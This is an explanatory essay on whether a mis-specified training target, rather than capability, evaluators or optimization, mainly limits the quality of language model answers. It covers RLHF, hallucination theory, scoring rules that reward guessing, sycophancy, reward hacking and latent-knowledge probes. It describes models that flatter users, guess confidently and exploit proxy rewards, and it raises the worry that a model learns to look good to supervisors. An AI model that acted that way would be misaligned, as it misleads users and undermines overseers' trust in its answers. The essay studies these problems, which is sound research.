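# Whether a mis-specified training target is what mainly limits the quality of language model answers

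## The claim, its rivals and how to tell them apart

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants built on these models answer questions, write code and give advice, but some of their answers contain invented facts, agree with a user who is wrong, or present a guess as certain. One explanation is that the training target is mis-specified, meaning that the answers that score best on it are not the best answers. The training target is whatever training rewards or imitates, whether the designers wrote it down or it is implicit in the data. On this view, the model already has what it needs to give better answers, but it was trained to do something else. According to rival explanations, the main problem may be that the model lacks the ability, that the training procedure stops short of the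 target, or that the people and programs that apply the target to particular answers do so badly.

Quality here covers helpfulness, accuracy and calibrated uncertainty. A helpful answer gets the user further with the task, and an accurate one is true. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Calibration allows abstention, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. Quality here does not cover whether an answer could harm a third party.

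### How an assistant is made

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, says that a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it. Given a question, a base model may well produce four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

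Those later stages are called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI post-trained its base model GPT-3 to make a family of assistants called InstructGPT. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. The developers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the developers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. Finally, the developers used a reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the assistant so that its answers to a further 31,000 prompts received higher scores from the reward model. The steps from ranking onwards are called reinforcement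 learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The recipe has three parts, each of which can fail separately. The training target consists of the instructions to the contractors and the answers they wrote. The contractors and the reward model are the evaluator, which applies the target to particular answers. The reinforcement learning algorithm is the optimizer, which moves the model towards whatever the evaluator rewards. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

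Developers have since added to the recipe. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known one, code passes its tests, or a reply obeys a stated constraint. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on openly documented models, describes this program as a deterministic rule-based verifier. The program applies its rule exactly as written, so the evaluator and the written target nearly coincide, though the rule itself may still be a poor one.

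The Olmo 3 family, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, went through all of these stages in the open. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that such training consumes, describes how the developers took a shared base model through pretraining, a "mid-training" stage and an extension to longer texts, then branched it into an instruction-following variant and a reasoning variant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report, describes training each variant with supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. Training by reward can only choose among answers that the model sometimes produces, and the model learns nothing from a prompt on which nearly every attempt succeeds. The developers therefore discarded prompts that the model already solved too often before they began the reinforcement learning.

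### Where the claim comes from

The claim goes back to a 2020 post on GPT-3 by John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. GPT-3 was then a base model with 175 billion parameters. Users had noticed that it often failed to add numbers when asked plainly but succeeded when the prompt listed a few solved sums. Wentworth saw this as a simple example of the alignment problem, because the model had the ability but it was hard to turn what a person wanted into a specification the system would act on. Since GPT-3 was trained to mimic human writing, the user had to find an opening that, in real human writing, would probably be followed by the desired text.

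His example of a hard case was a cheap fusion generator. Suppose a future model had enough physics in it to design one. Most human writing that claims to explain such a device is by cranks, so a faithful imitator would continue the prompt with crank physics, and nothing in the training would lead it to give the better answer.

Wentworth conceded that capability was plainly a more immediate limit on GPT-3 at the time than this was, because the model had little working memory and a poor understanding of the world, and no prompt would make it do long addition. His argument was about the trend, since developers knew how to increase capability by making the model and its data larger, but nobody had a comparable method for specifying tasks.

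A commenter objected that "alignment" was becoming a name for every difference between the current system and an ideal one. He imagined a classifier that uses numerical representations of words to sort them into things people like and dislike. It performs badly, and someone declares that the alignment problem remains unsolved, but richer representations then fix it because the fault was in the representations. Wentworth replied that a failure is not an alignment failure if better general-purpose predictive power would fix it. Under this test, if a system learns to predict X, the alignment question is whether X is what people want, and predicting X more accurately does not change the answer.

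The test does exclude the commenter's classifier. But it is hard to apply because it depends on what a stronger model would do, and a stronger model may also be better at guessing what the writer of a clumsy prompt meant. The test also sorts failures into only two groups, those due to limited capability and all others. The second group includes careless raters, unfinished training runs and badly chosen targets, each of which needs a different remedy.

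A dispute the same year over a transcript from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, showed how little anyone could tell from outputs alone. A player tried to teach a character called John to recognise balanced parentheses, and John never learned. GPT-3 may have been unable to do the task, or it may have been able to but produced errors because a story about a slow pupil would probably contain them. One observer offered OpenAI a thousand dollars for a definitive answer and expected the money to go unclaimed. Another played the game himself, introducing brilliant mathematicians, a programming console and a calculator that was supposed to print whether an expression was balanced. He still got wrong answers, sometimes ending in an endless run of opening brackets. These results fit inability better than role-play, but they do not prove it, because no number of bad samples can rule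 out an ability that a good one could still reveal.

Several researchers objected to describing GPT-3 as pretending. They argued that it predicted text, and a prediction that a pupil will fail is not a lie. One participant proposed a measurement that avoids the idea of pretending. Researchers would put the same question to a character described as clever and to one described as dull, then compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct answer. A large gap would mean that the model's ordinary output understates what it can do. Repeating the comparison on increasingly hard questions would show the limit of that ability.

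*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) turned the idea into a research programme. In Cotra's main example, GPT-3 had absorbed a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, quite possibly enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, yet it tended to write as a random internet user would. She asked how to get the best health advice GPT-3 could give, and how people who understood less than the model could recognise that advice. She wanted work on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no simple formula for success. This excluded the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, because its record of wins and losses is enough to train it to its full strength. She also excluded making the model larger, because the aim was to realise the potential of a model of fixed size.

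Cotra suggested practicing with an arrangement she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that the model does better than one group of people but worse than another. In translation, for example, the model might do better than people who speak only one of the languages but worse than fluent bilinguals. The less able group must then train the model, using whatever tools and procedures help, until it does as well as if the experts had trained it. Researchers use the experts' judgments to check whether this worked.

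Cotra's proposal assumes that the model already has the knowledge to be drawn out, and one reply questioned this. GPT-3 might have a reasonably accurate picture of medicine overlaid with the errors of the people it imitates, in which case the right training could remove the errors. Or it might have a jumble of things people say about illness, with nothing to mark the true ones, in which case training could not extract the truth, which would have to come from outside the model. Which of these holds is an empirical question about latent knowledge, information that can be recovered from a model but is missing from its ordinary answers. Another critic accepted the goal but worried that if human feedback alone decides whether the project has succeeded, the model may learn to look good to its supervisors. That worry concerns the evaluator more than the training target, and it follows from Cotra's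 own question about recognising good advice.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the code-writing model Codex, gives a more exact test. It counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or a similar technique can get the model to do it. A model is "intent misaligned" if it produces B where the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. The experiment used prompts with subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs one step too far. Codex wrote buggier code after these prompts than after clean ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

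That last result bears directly on Wentworth's test, because better prediction made the failure worse, as one would expect of a system that learned to continue bad code with bad code. The evidence has two weaknesses. The experimenters assumed, but did not show, that light fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognise the instruction. They also acknowledged that unusual prompts might leave the model unable to write good code, though they thought this unlikely to matter much because the same bugs are common in ordinary public code.

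Ouyang and colleagues then measured the effect of the mismatch between predicting text and answering people. They called the next-token objective "misaligned", and their raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85 per cent of the time. This fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3 received a prompt with worked examples, so prompting alone recovered part of the difference. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT invented content 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

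The target therefore seriously limited the models of 2020, and training on a few tens of thousands of prompts did a good deal to relieve that limit. The measure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the judges belonged to the workforce whose preferences had defined the target, although raters who had produced no training data gave similar verdicts. More important, the comparison was with a model that had no post-training, which all of today's assistants have had. The open question is whether the targets of post-training are now the main limit on the quality of answers.

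### Four explanations

Each of the four explanations predicts that a different intervention would help most. If specification is the main limit, changing what training rewards should bring large gains, even with the same model, judges and amount of training. If capability is the main limit, such changes should achieve little until a better pretrained model is available. If the evaluator is the main limit, the written target is sound, and more careful raters or a more faithful reward model would lead to better answers under the same guidelines. If optimization is the main limit, the target and the evaluator already rank the good answers highest, and the model needs more training or a better algorithm to produce them.

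Some real cases are harder to classify. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages and measured how often it agreed with a user's mistaken view. The rate more than doubled at the preference stage and stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed. The developers had built 125,000 of the preference pairs by a rule of thumb, with a large model writing the preferred answer and a very small model writing the rejected one. Training on only those pairs led to more agreement than training on only the pairs judged by another model, GPT-4.1. This suggests that the rule of thumb contributed to the increase, which might otherwise have been blamed on human raters' fondness for flattery. The rule could be called a bad evaluator, since it stands in for a judge, or a bad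 target, since it is built into the data. Under the definitions used here, it is part of the target.

The definition of a capability limit is similarly uncertain. A model has reached one when no moderate amount of training could get it to give a good answer, but "moderate" has no agreed value. If more training counts as elicitation (getting a model to show an ability it already has), a smaller share of failures counts as capability limits.

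### Dividing up the shortfall

Some bookkeeping helps to keep the explanations apart. The split below is a device for this purpose, not a finding, and no experiment has measured all of its terms. Let I be the quality of ideal answers, and B the best quality that the given model could reach. Let T be the quality that would result from optimizing the written target perfectly, and E the quality that would result from optimizing the evaluator's scores perfectly. A is the quality that training actually achieved. Then

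I − A = (I − B) + (B − T) + (T − E) + (E − A)

and the four brackets are the capability, specification, evaluator and optimization terms. They add up because each intermediate quantity appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

An invented test of 100 questions gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for abstaining. Ideal answers score 100. The model at its best answers 70 questions correctly and abstains on the other 30, for a score of 70. If the training target counts only right answers, guessing can only raise the training score, so the model guesses on all 30 and gets 3 right. With 73 right answers and 27 wrong, it scores 46 on the test. If the evaluator also favours answers that agree with the user, and this turns 10 right answers into wrong ones, the score falls to 26. If incomplete training turns 5 more right answers into wrong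 ones, the score falls to 16.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal answers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | |
| Model at its best | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 30 (capability) |
| Written target, perfectly optimized | 73 | 27 | 0 | 46 | 24 (specification) |
| Evaluator's scores, perfectly optimized | 63 | 37 | 0 | 26 | 20 (evaluator) |
| Training as it happened | 58 | 42 | 0 | 16 | 10 (optimization) |

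The first two terms cannot be negative, because nothing beats the ideal and no target can take a model beyond its own best, but the last two can. If the raters ignore their guidelines and reward an honest "I don't know", and do not favour agreement, optimizing their scores would bring the model back to 70. The evaluator term would then be 46 − 70 = −24, because the raters' departure from the guidelines corrected the error in the target. The optimization term can be negative if the evaluator favours agreement but training stops when only 5 of the 10 right answers have become wrong, with no other losses. The model then has 68 right and 32 wrong, a score of 36, and the term is 26 − 36 = −10. Stopping early gives better answers here because it avoids over-optimization, in which further training raises the evaluator's score but lowers true quality.

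The sizes of the terms also depend on the order in which we remove the causes. If we start from the actual score of 16 and remove the capability limit first, the model can answer all 100 questions. It no longer needs to guess, so giving no credit for abstention doesn't lower its score. The agreeable evaluator still spoils 10 answers and the incomplete training 5, which leaves 85 right and 15 wrong, a score of 70. Capability now accounts for 54 points and specification for none, while the evaluator and optimization terms stay at 20 and 10 and the total stays at 84.

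The largest term in the table may therefore not be the main bottleneck, which is better defined as the cause whose removal alone would gain the most. In the invented case that is capability, at 54 points, compared with 24 for the target, 20 for the evaluator and 10 for the optimization. The table made capability and specification look nearly equal.

The definition has an awkward consequence when two causes mask each other's effects. Suppose the evaluator also marks down every "I don't know", regardless of the guidelines. Correcting the guidelines alone then gains nothing, because the model still gets higher scores by guessing. Making the evaluator follow the old guidelines gains 20, and doing both gains 44. So if an experiment corrected only the guidelines and found no improvement, it would be wrong to conclude that the target wasn't limiting answer quality.

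The definition also leaves out how much work each fix takes. Removing a capability limit may require a new pretraining run, while changing a scoring rule may take an afternoon, so a developer could sensibly start with the scoring rule even if the gain is smaller.

The answer also depends on how strong the model is. If the invented model knew 95 of the 100 answers and guessed wrongly on the other 5 under the same target, the same evaluator and incomplete training would bring its score down to 60. Removing the capability limit on its own would then gain 10 points, correcting the target 5, finishing the training 10 and replacing the evaluator 20. The unchanged evaluator would now be the main bottleneck.

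## What the theory of training and scoring proves

The model in the invented test guessed because it could not answer some questions and its training target gave no credit for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about each of these causes. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. They study hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

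Their result on pretraining explains why a model that has only learned to predict text will produce such falsehoods, and their result on scoring explains why post-training may fail to remove them. The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), keeps both results and adds an experiment.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

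Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make errors even if all of its training text is true, and that text can include many admissions of ignorance. They prove this by comparing the task of writing valid text with the task of recognising it.

Divide all plausible strings of text into a set V of valid ones and a set E of erroneous ones. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives no probability to E. The model has learned its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E. In the recognition task, half of the test items come from the training distribution and half come uniformly at random from E, and a classifier has to label each one valid or erroneous. Any language model can serve as the classifier if we accept the strings to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous strings.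 Let err_iiv (for "is it valid") be the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong. Then every model satisfies

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the probability that p̂ gives to the accepted strings taken together and the probability that p gives them.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an erroneous string, the model produces that string with a probability above 1/|E|, but the string makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier rejects valid strings that carry 30 per cent of the probability in the training text, those strings make up 15 per cent of the test. The model must then put a probability within δ of 30 per cent on the strings the classifier rejects. At most |V|/|E| of that can fall on valid strings,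 because the model gives each rejected string a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must fall on errors.

An example with a birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the training text omits a certain person's birthday, writers always give a date when discussing birthdays, and only the true date counts as valid. The other 364 dates are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is one half, and δ is zero because it accepts no strings. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7 per cent.

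If "I don't know" also counts as valid, a model that always gives this reply makes no errors. The model puts all of its probability on a reply that writers in this example never give, so δ rises to 1 and the bound still holds. A model can therefore avoid the errors only if it stops matching its training text.

Pretraining makes that way out unlikely because it minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. If the model gave the accepted strings too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss under this scaling, so a model flexible enough to make the adjustment should end pretraining with a small δ. They call this property calibration, but it concerns the probabilities a model gives to strings, not the confidence it states to a user. An assistant that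 honestly says "I don't know" about every obscure birthday can be badly calibrated in this sense.

For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the argument gives a more concrete bound based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If a training set mentions Einstein's birthday five times, Mozart's three times and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is two in ten, or 20 per cent. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be new. The singleton rate therefore estimates how often users will ask about facts missing from the training text. The unavoidable errors are on those unseen facts, and a model can in principle memorise the ones it has seen once.

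Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower. It is the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear once) minus δ, which measures miscalibration, minus 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, and minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is about 18.9 per cent with a billion examples but 7.7 per cent with a million, so the summary is accurate only for large training sets. The theorem also describes a learner that comes close to the bound by memorising every answer in its training data. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

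No calibrated learner can do much better, because the training data contain nothing about an unseen fact. The proof uses this by treating the true answer as if it were chosen only after training. This part of the theory therefore describes a capability limit, and no change to the training target would supply the missing date. The target does affect how the model responds when it lacks the date, since a model that imitates writers who knew the answer gives dates as often as they did.

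In the theory, errors can also arise because a model is a poor fit for the task, which makes err_iiv high even for things the training text covers. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. V3 receives text as tokens of several letters each, which makes letters awkward to count, but spelling the word out before answering could remove this limit.

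The singleton theorem explains invented references less well. People usually mention a publication in several places, so the singleton rate should be low, yet references have been a well-known source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but a large share of factual errors may come from something other than missing information. They also report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the predicted relation between hallucinations, singletons and calibration.

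### Whether some error is unavoidable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the theory of computation to reach a broader conclusion. They define a hallucination as an answer that differs from a "ground truth" function, which assigns correct answers to questions, and prove that for any computable language model there are ground truths on which it hallucinates. They prove this by diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than natural numbers.

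We can list all the models in some family as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If we define the correct answer to each question sᵢ as something other than what hᵢ replies, every model is wrong about at least one question. If we define it so that it differs from the replies of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, every model is wrong infinitely often. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the construction to models that output probabilities, by defining the correct answers at each step as everything except the model's most probable reply.

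The theorem proves that some ground truth contradicts every language model in the list, but that ground truth is chosen for this purpose. The facts people ask assistants about, such as the boiling point of water or the date of a treaty, are not chosen this way, so the theorem does not show that they also contradict every model.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a version with a less artificial truth, the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure does this correctly in every case. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could combine it with a table of the right answers for those programs and have the procedure that Turing ruled out. Any computable model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely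 many programs. Mohsin and colleagues point out that users do ask whether a loop will terminate.

Most loops that people write are far easier than the worst case, and a model can fail on infinitely many questions without failing often. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, and an assistant could get them all wrong without a typical user noticing. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger form of the impossibility theorem, in which there is a single ground truth on which every language model fails infinitely often, but argues that the probability of meeting such failures can be made negligible.

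Allowing models to abstain weakens the practical conclusion further. A program that always replies "I don't know" is computable, so by these general theorems it must "hallucinate" infinitely often, which is possible only if the ground truth counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Mohsin and colleagues likewise allow their model to answer only yes or no. Kalai and colleagues instead allow abstention, and describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to anything else. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is not inevitable.

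Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, argue that if the computability result is correct, developers should aim to manage and disclose hallucinations rather than eliminate them. That follows only if the assistant has to answer. The theorems do show that no system can always answer and always be right. This is again a limit on capability, and it applies equally to every training target, so it cannot explain why one model hallucinates more than another of the same ability.

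### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

If abstention can prevent hallucinations, why does post-training not make models abstain more? Kalai and colleagues look for the answer in the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one answer has some chance of being correct, so guessing it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

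The proof is only a few lines long and does not depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a model that can search the web whenever its search fails. It assumes that each question has a correct answer other than "I don't know", which excludes tests with deliberately unanswerable questions. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found right-or-wrong grading in nine. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, an admission of ignorance might still count as unhelpful and score lower than a reply rated fair despite factual errors.

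Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). For a model whose answer has probability c of being correct, the expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60 per cent sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from guessing, so it should abstain. Under plain grading the same guess is worth 0.6 and the model should make it.

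| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60 per cent confidence | Expected score at 80 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. The *Nature* version gives the correct penalty, 3. It also describes an equivalent rule that some readers may find easier, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t, the threshold.

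Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national examinations have used them. Telling the model the penalty is newer. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, as Kalai and colleagues illustrate by comparing an invented acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. A model that suits one of these uses will do badly on the other if the threshold is hidden, but a single model can in principle do well at every threshold if it is told which one applies.

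The experiment in the *Nature* version tests whether this would change which methods look worth adopting. It uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The experimenters ran four models in February 2026, with and without the method, and with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. In the table below, each arrow goes from the score without the method to the score with it.

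| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score with penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would reject the method for all four models, although it reduced their errors. When the prompt stated the rule, the method improved every score. The accuracy gains are less impressive than they look, because the experimenters changed the method for that condition. The rule told the model never to abstain, so they had it choose the better of its two answers instead.

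Telling the models the scoring rule did not produce good judgment either. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models answered too often without the method and scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain from every question. This result tests a correct scoring rule in the prompt rather than in the training target. Experiments that train models to abstain or to state their confidence come closer to testing the claim.

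The step from tests to training is the weakest part of the argument. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, but do not measure how strong this pressure is. The link is direct for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because if the checking program gives no reward for abstaining, the result about guessing applies to the training target itself. The link is looser for RLHF, because raters can prefer an honest admission of ignorance, and the proof does not rule this out.

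OpenAI's written guidelines already rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but this ranking does not determine how often a model should guess. Abstention could earn 1 per cent of the credit for a correct answer or 99 per cent without changing the ranking, yet the first rule rewards almost any guess and the second rewards almost none. Because the ranking sets no threshold for guessing, it leaves most of the behaviour unspecified. It therefore does not show that the target is sound and that the fault lies with whatever applies it.

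OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, provide some evidence that post-training changes how a model handles uncertainty. The pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blames the loss of calibration on penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as an error. The measurements are consistent with that explanation, but they compare the model before and after a whole stage of training, so they can't show whether the grading caused the change.

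Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* goes further in blaming the training target. It compares models to pupils who guess in exams, and concludes that false answers are a failure of alignment because training rewards correct guesses and does not punish wrong ones. This fits right-or-wrong grading, but not pretraining, where cross-entropy loss punishes misplaced confidence. If the model has not seen a person's birthday, spreading probability evenly over the year gives a loss of 5.9, while putting 90 per cent on one wrong date and the rest evenly on the others gives 8.2. Pretraining therefore favours the even spread, and a false date appears when the software samples one answer from it.

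The essay also concedes that the model often has no better answer than its guess, which limits the claim about the training target. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, and then told it always to guess. Its correct answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent and its wrong answers from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. A target that rewards guessing would therefore add almost ten wrong answers for each extra correct one. Correcting that target would remove those extra wrong answers but leave most of the questions unanswered.

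So the theory supports the claim that a mis-specified target explains confident guessing, but not that it explains why models lack the right answer. In the invented test, the unanswered questions belong to the capability term, and the loss from guessing at them belongs to the specification term. The proofs establish that both terms can be positive, but their sizes have to be measured by experiment. The proofs also don't establish whether the facts missing from GPT-5-mini's answers were absent from its training text or were stored but not produced, since the singleton theorem covers only absent facts.

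### When a higher proxy reward means a lower true one

Plain grading is an example of a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute for what the designers want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to optimize a proxy. They study policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

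This requirement is very strong. If all policies are available, including those that choose at random, two reward functions can meet it only in trivial cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem and gives the condition more fully. Unless one of the rewards is constant, the two must rank all policies in the same way. Leaving a few terms out of the true reward, or ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes, is usually enough to violate the requirement.

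This is because expected reward adds up the reward of each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If two such sums use different rewards, some shift between actions will usually raise one and lower the other. For example, an assistant might be 90 per cent sure of its answer to one question and 60 per cent sure of its answer to another. The proxy is plain grading and the true reward is the threshold rule with a penalty of 3.

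| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain on both | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the surer one | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Answer both | 1.5 | 0 |

Both rewards rise from the first row to the second. From the second to the third, the proxy reward rises again, but the true reward loses everything it had gained. If training followed this path, it would first improve the assistant and then over-optimize it.

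When only a finite set of policies is available, a useful proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves this in a corrected theorem that needs only a mild condition on how the policies differ. For example, someone choosing between the first two rows of the table could safely use plain grading. But reinforcement learning adjusts probabilities gradually and can reach a vast range of policies, so it is closer to the case where the impossibility result holds.

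Even there, the result guarantees only that a harmful change exists among the available policies, not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes a different definition that starts from a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A proxy has to correlate with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. In the table, answering both questions would not count as reward hacking if the base policy abstained on both, because the true reward would be no lower than at the start. It would count if the base policy answered only the surer question.

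All of this holds whether the proxy is a written scoring rule, a reward model that has learned the raters' preferences imperfectly, or the raters' own habits. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues therefore applies to unreliable evaluators as much as to mis-specified targets, and it gives no reason to blame one more than the other.

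## Facts that models hold but do not state

The proofs about pretraining cover only facts that are missing from the training text, but a model may also fail to state a fact it has stored. The difference matters to the claim about the training target because a better target can only help a model state facts it has already stored. Because ordinary answers look the same in both cases, researchers have searched for stored facts in the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, and have also asked models the same questions under easier conditions.

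### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads information from these numbers while the model stays unchanged. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. To build a probe for truth, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, record the activations, and adjust the weights until the probe separates the two groups. If it also separates new statements, the activations contain something that correlates with truth. The model may or may not use that information when it writes an answer.

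This procedure requires someone who already knows which statements are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced a method that works without that knowledge. They were motivated by a version of the claim that the training target is mis-specified, arguing that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes and that a model trained for high ratings may make errors the raters cannot detect. Because they attributed these errors to the training objective rather than to a lack of capability, they expected that larger models alone would not correct them.

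Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write the question out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations for each version. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and a probability p⁻ that the "No" version is true. Training adjusts its weights to minimise

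[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second stops the probe from settling on one half for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case. Since no labels enter the formula, it sorts the questions into two groups without establishing which group has the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

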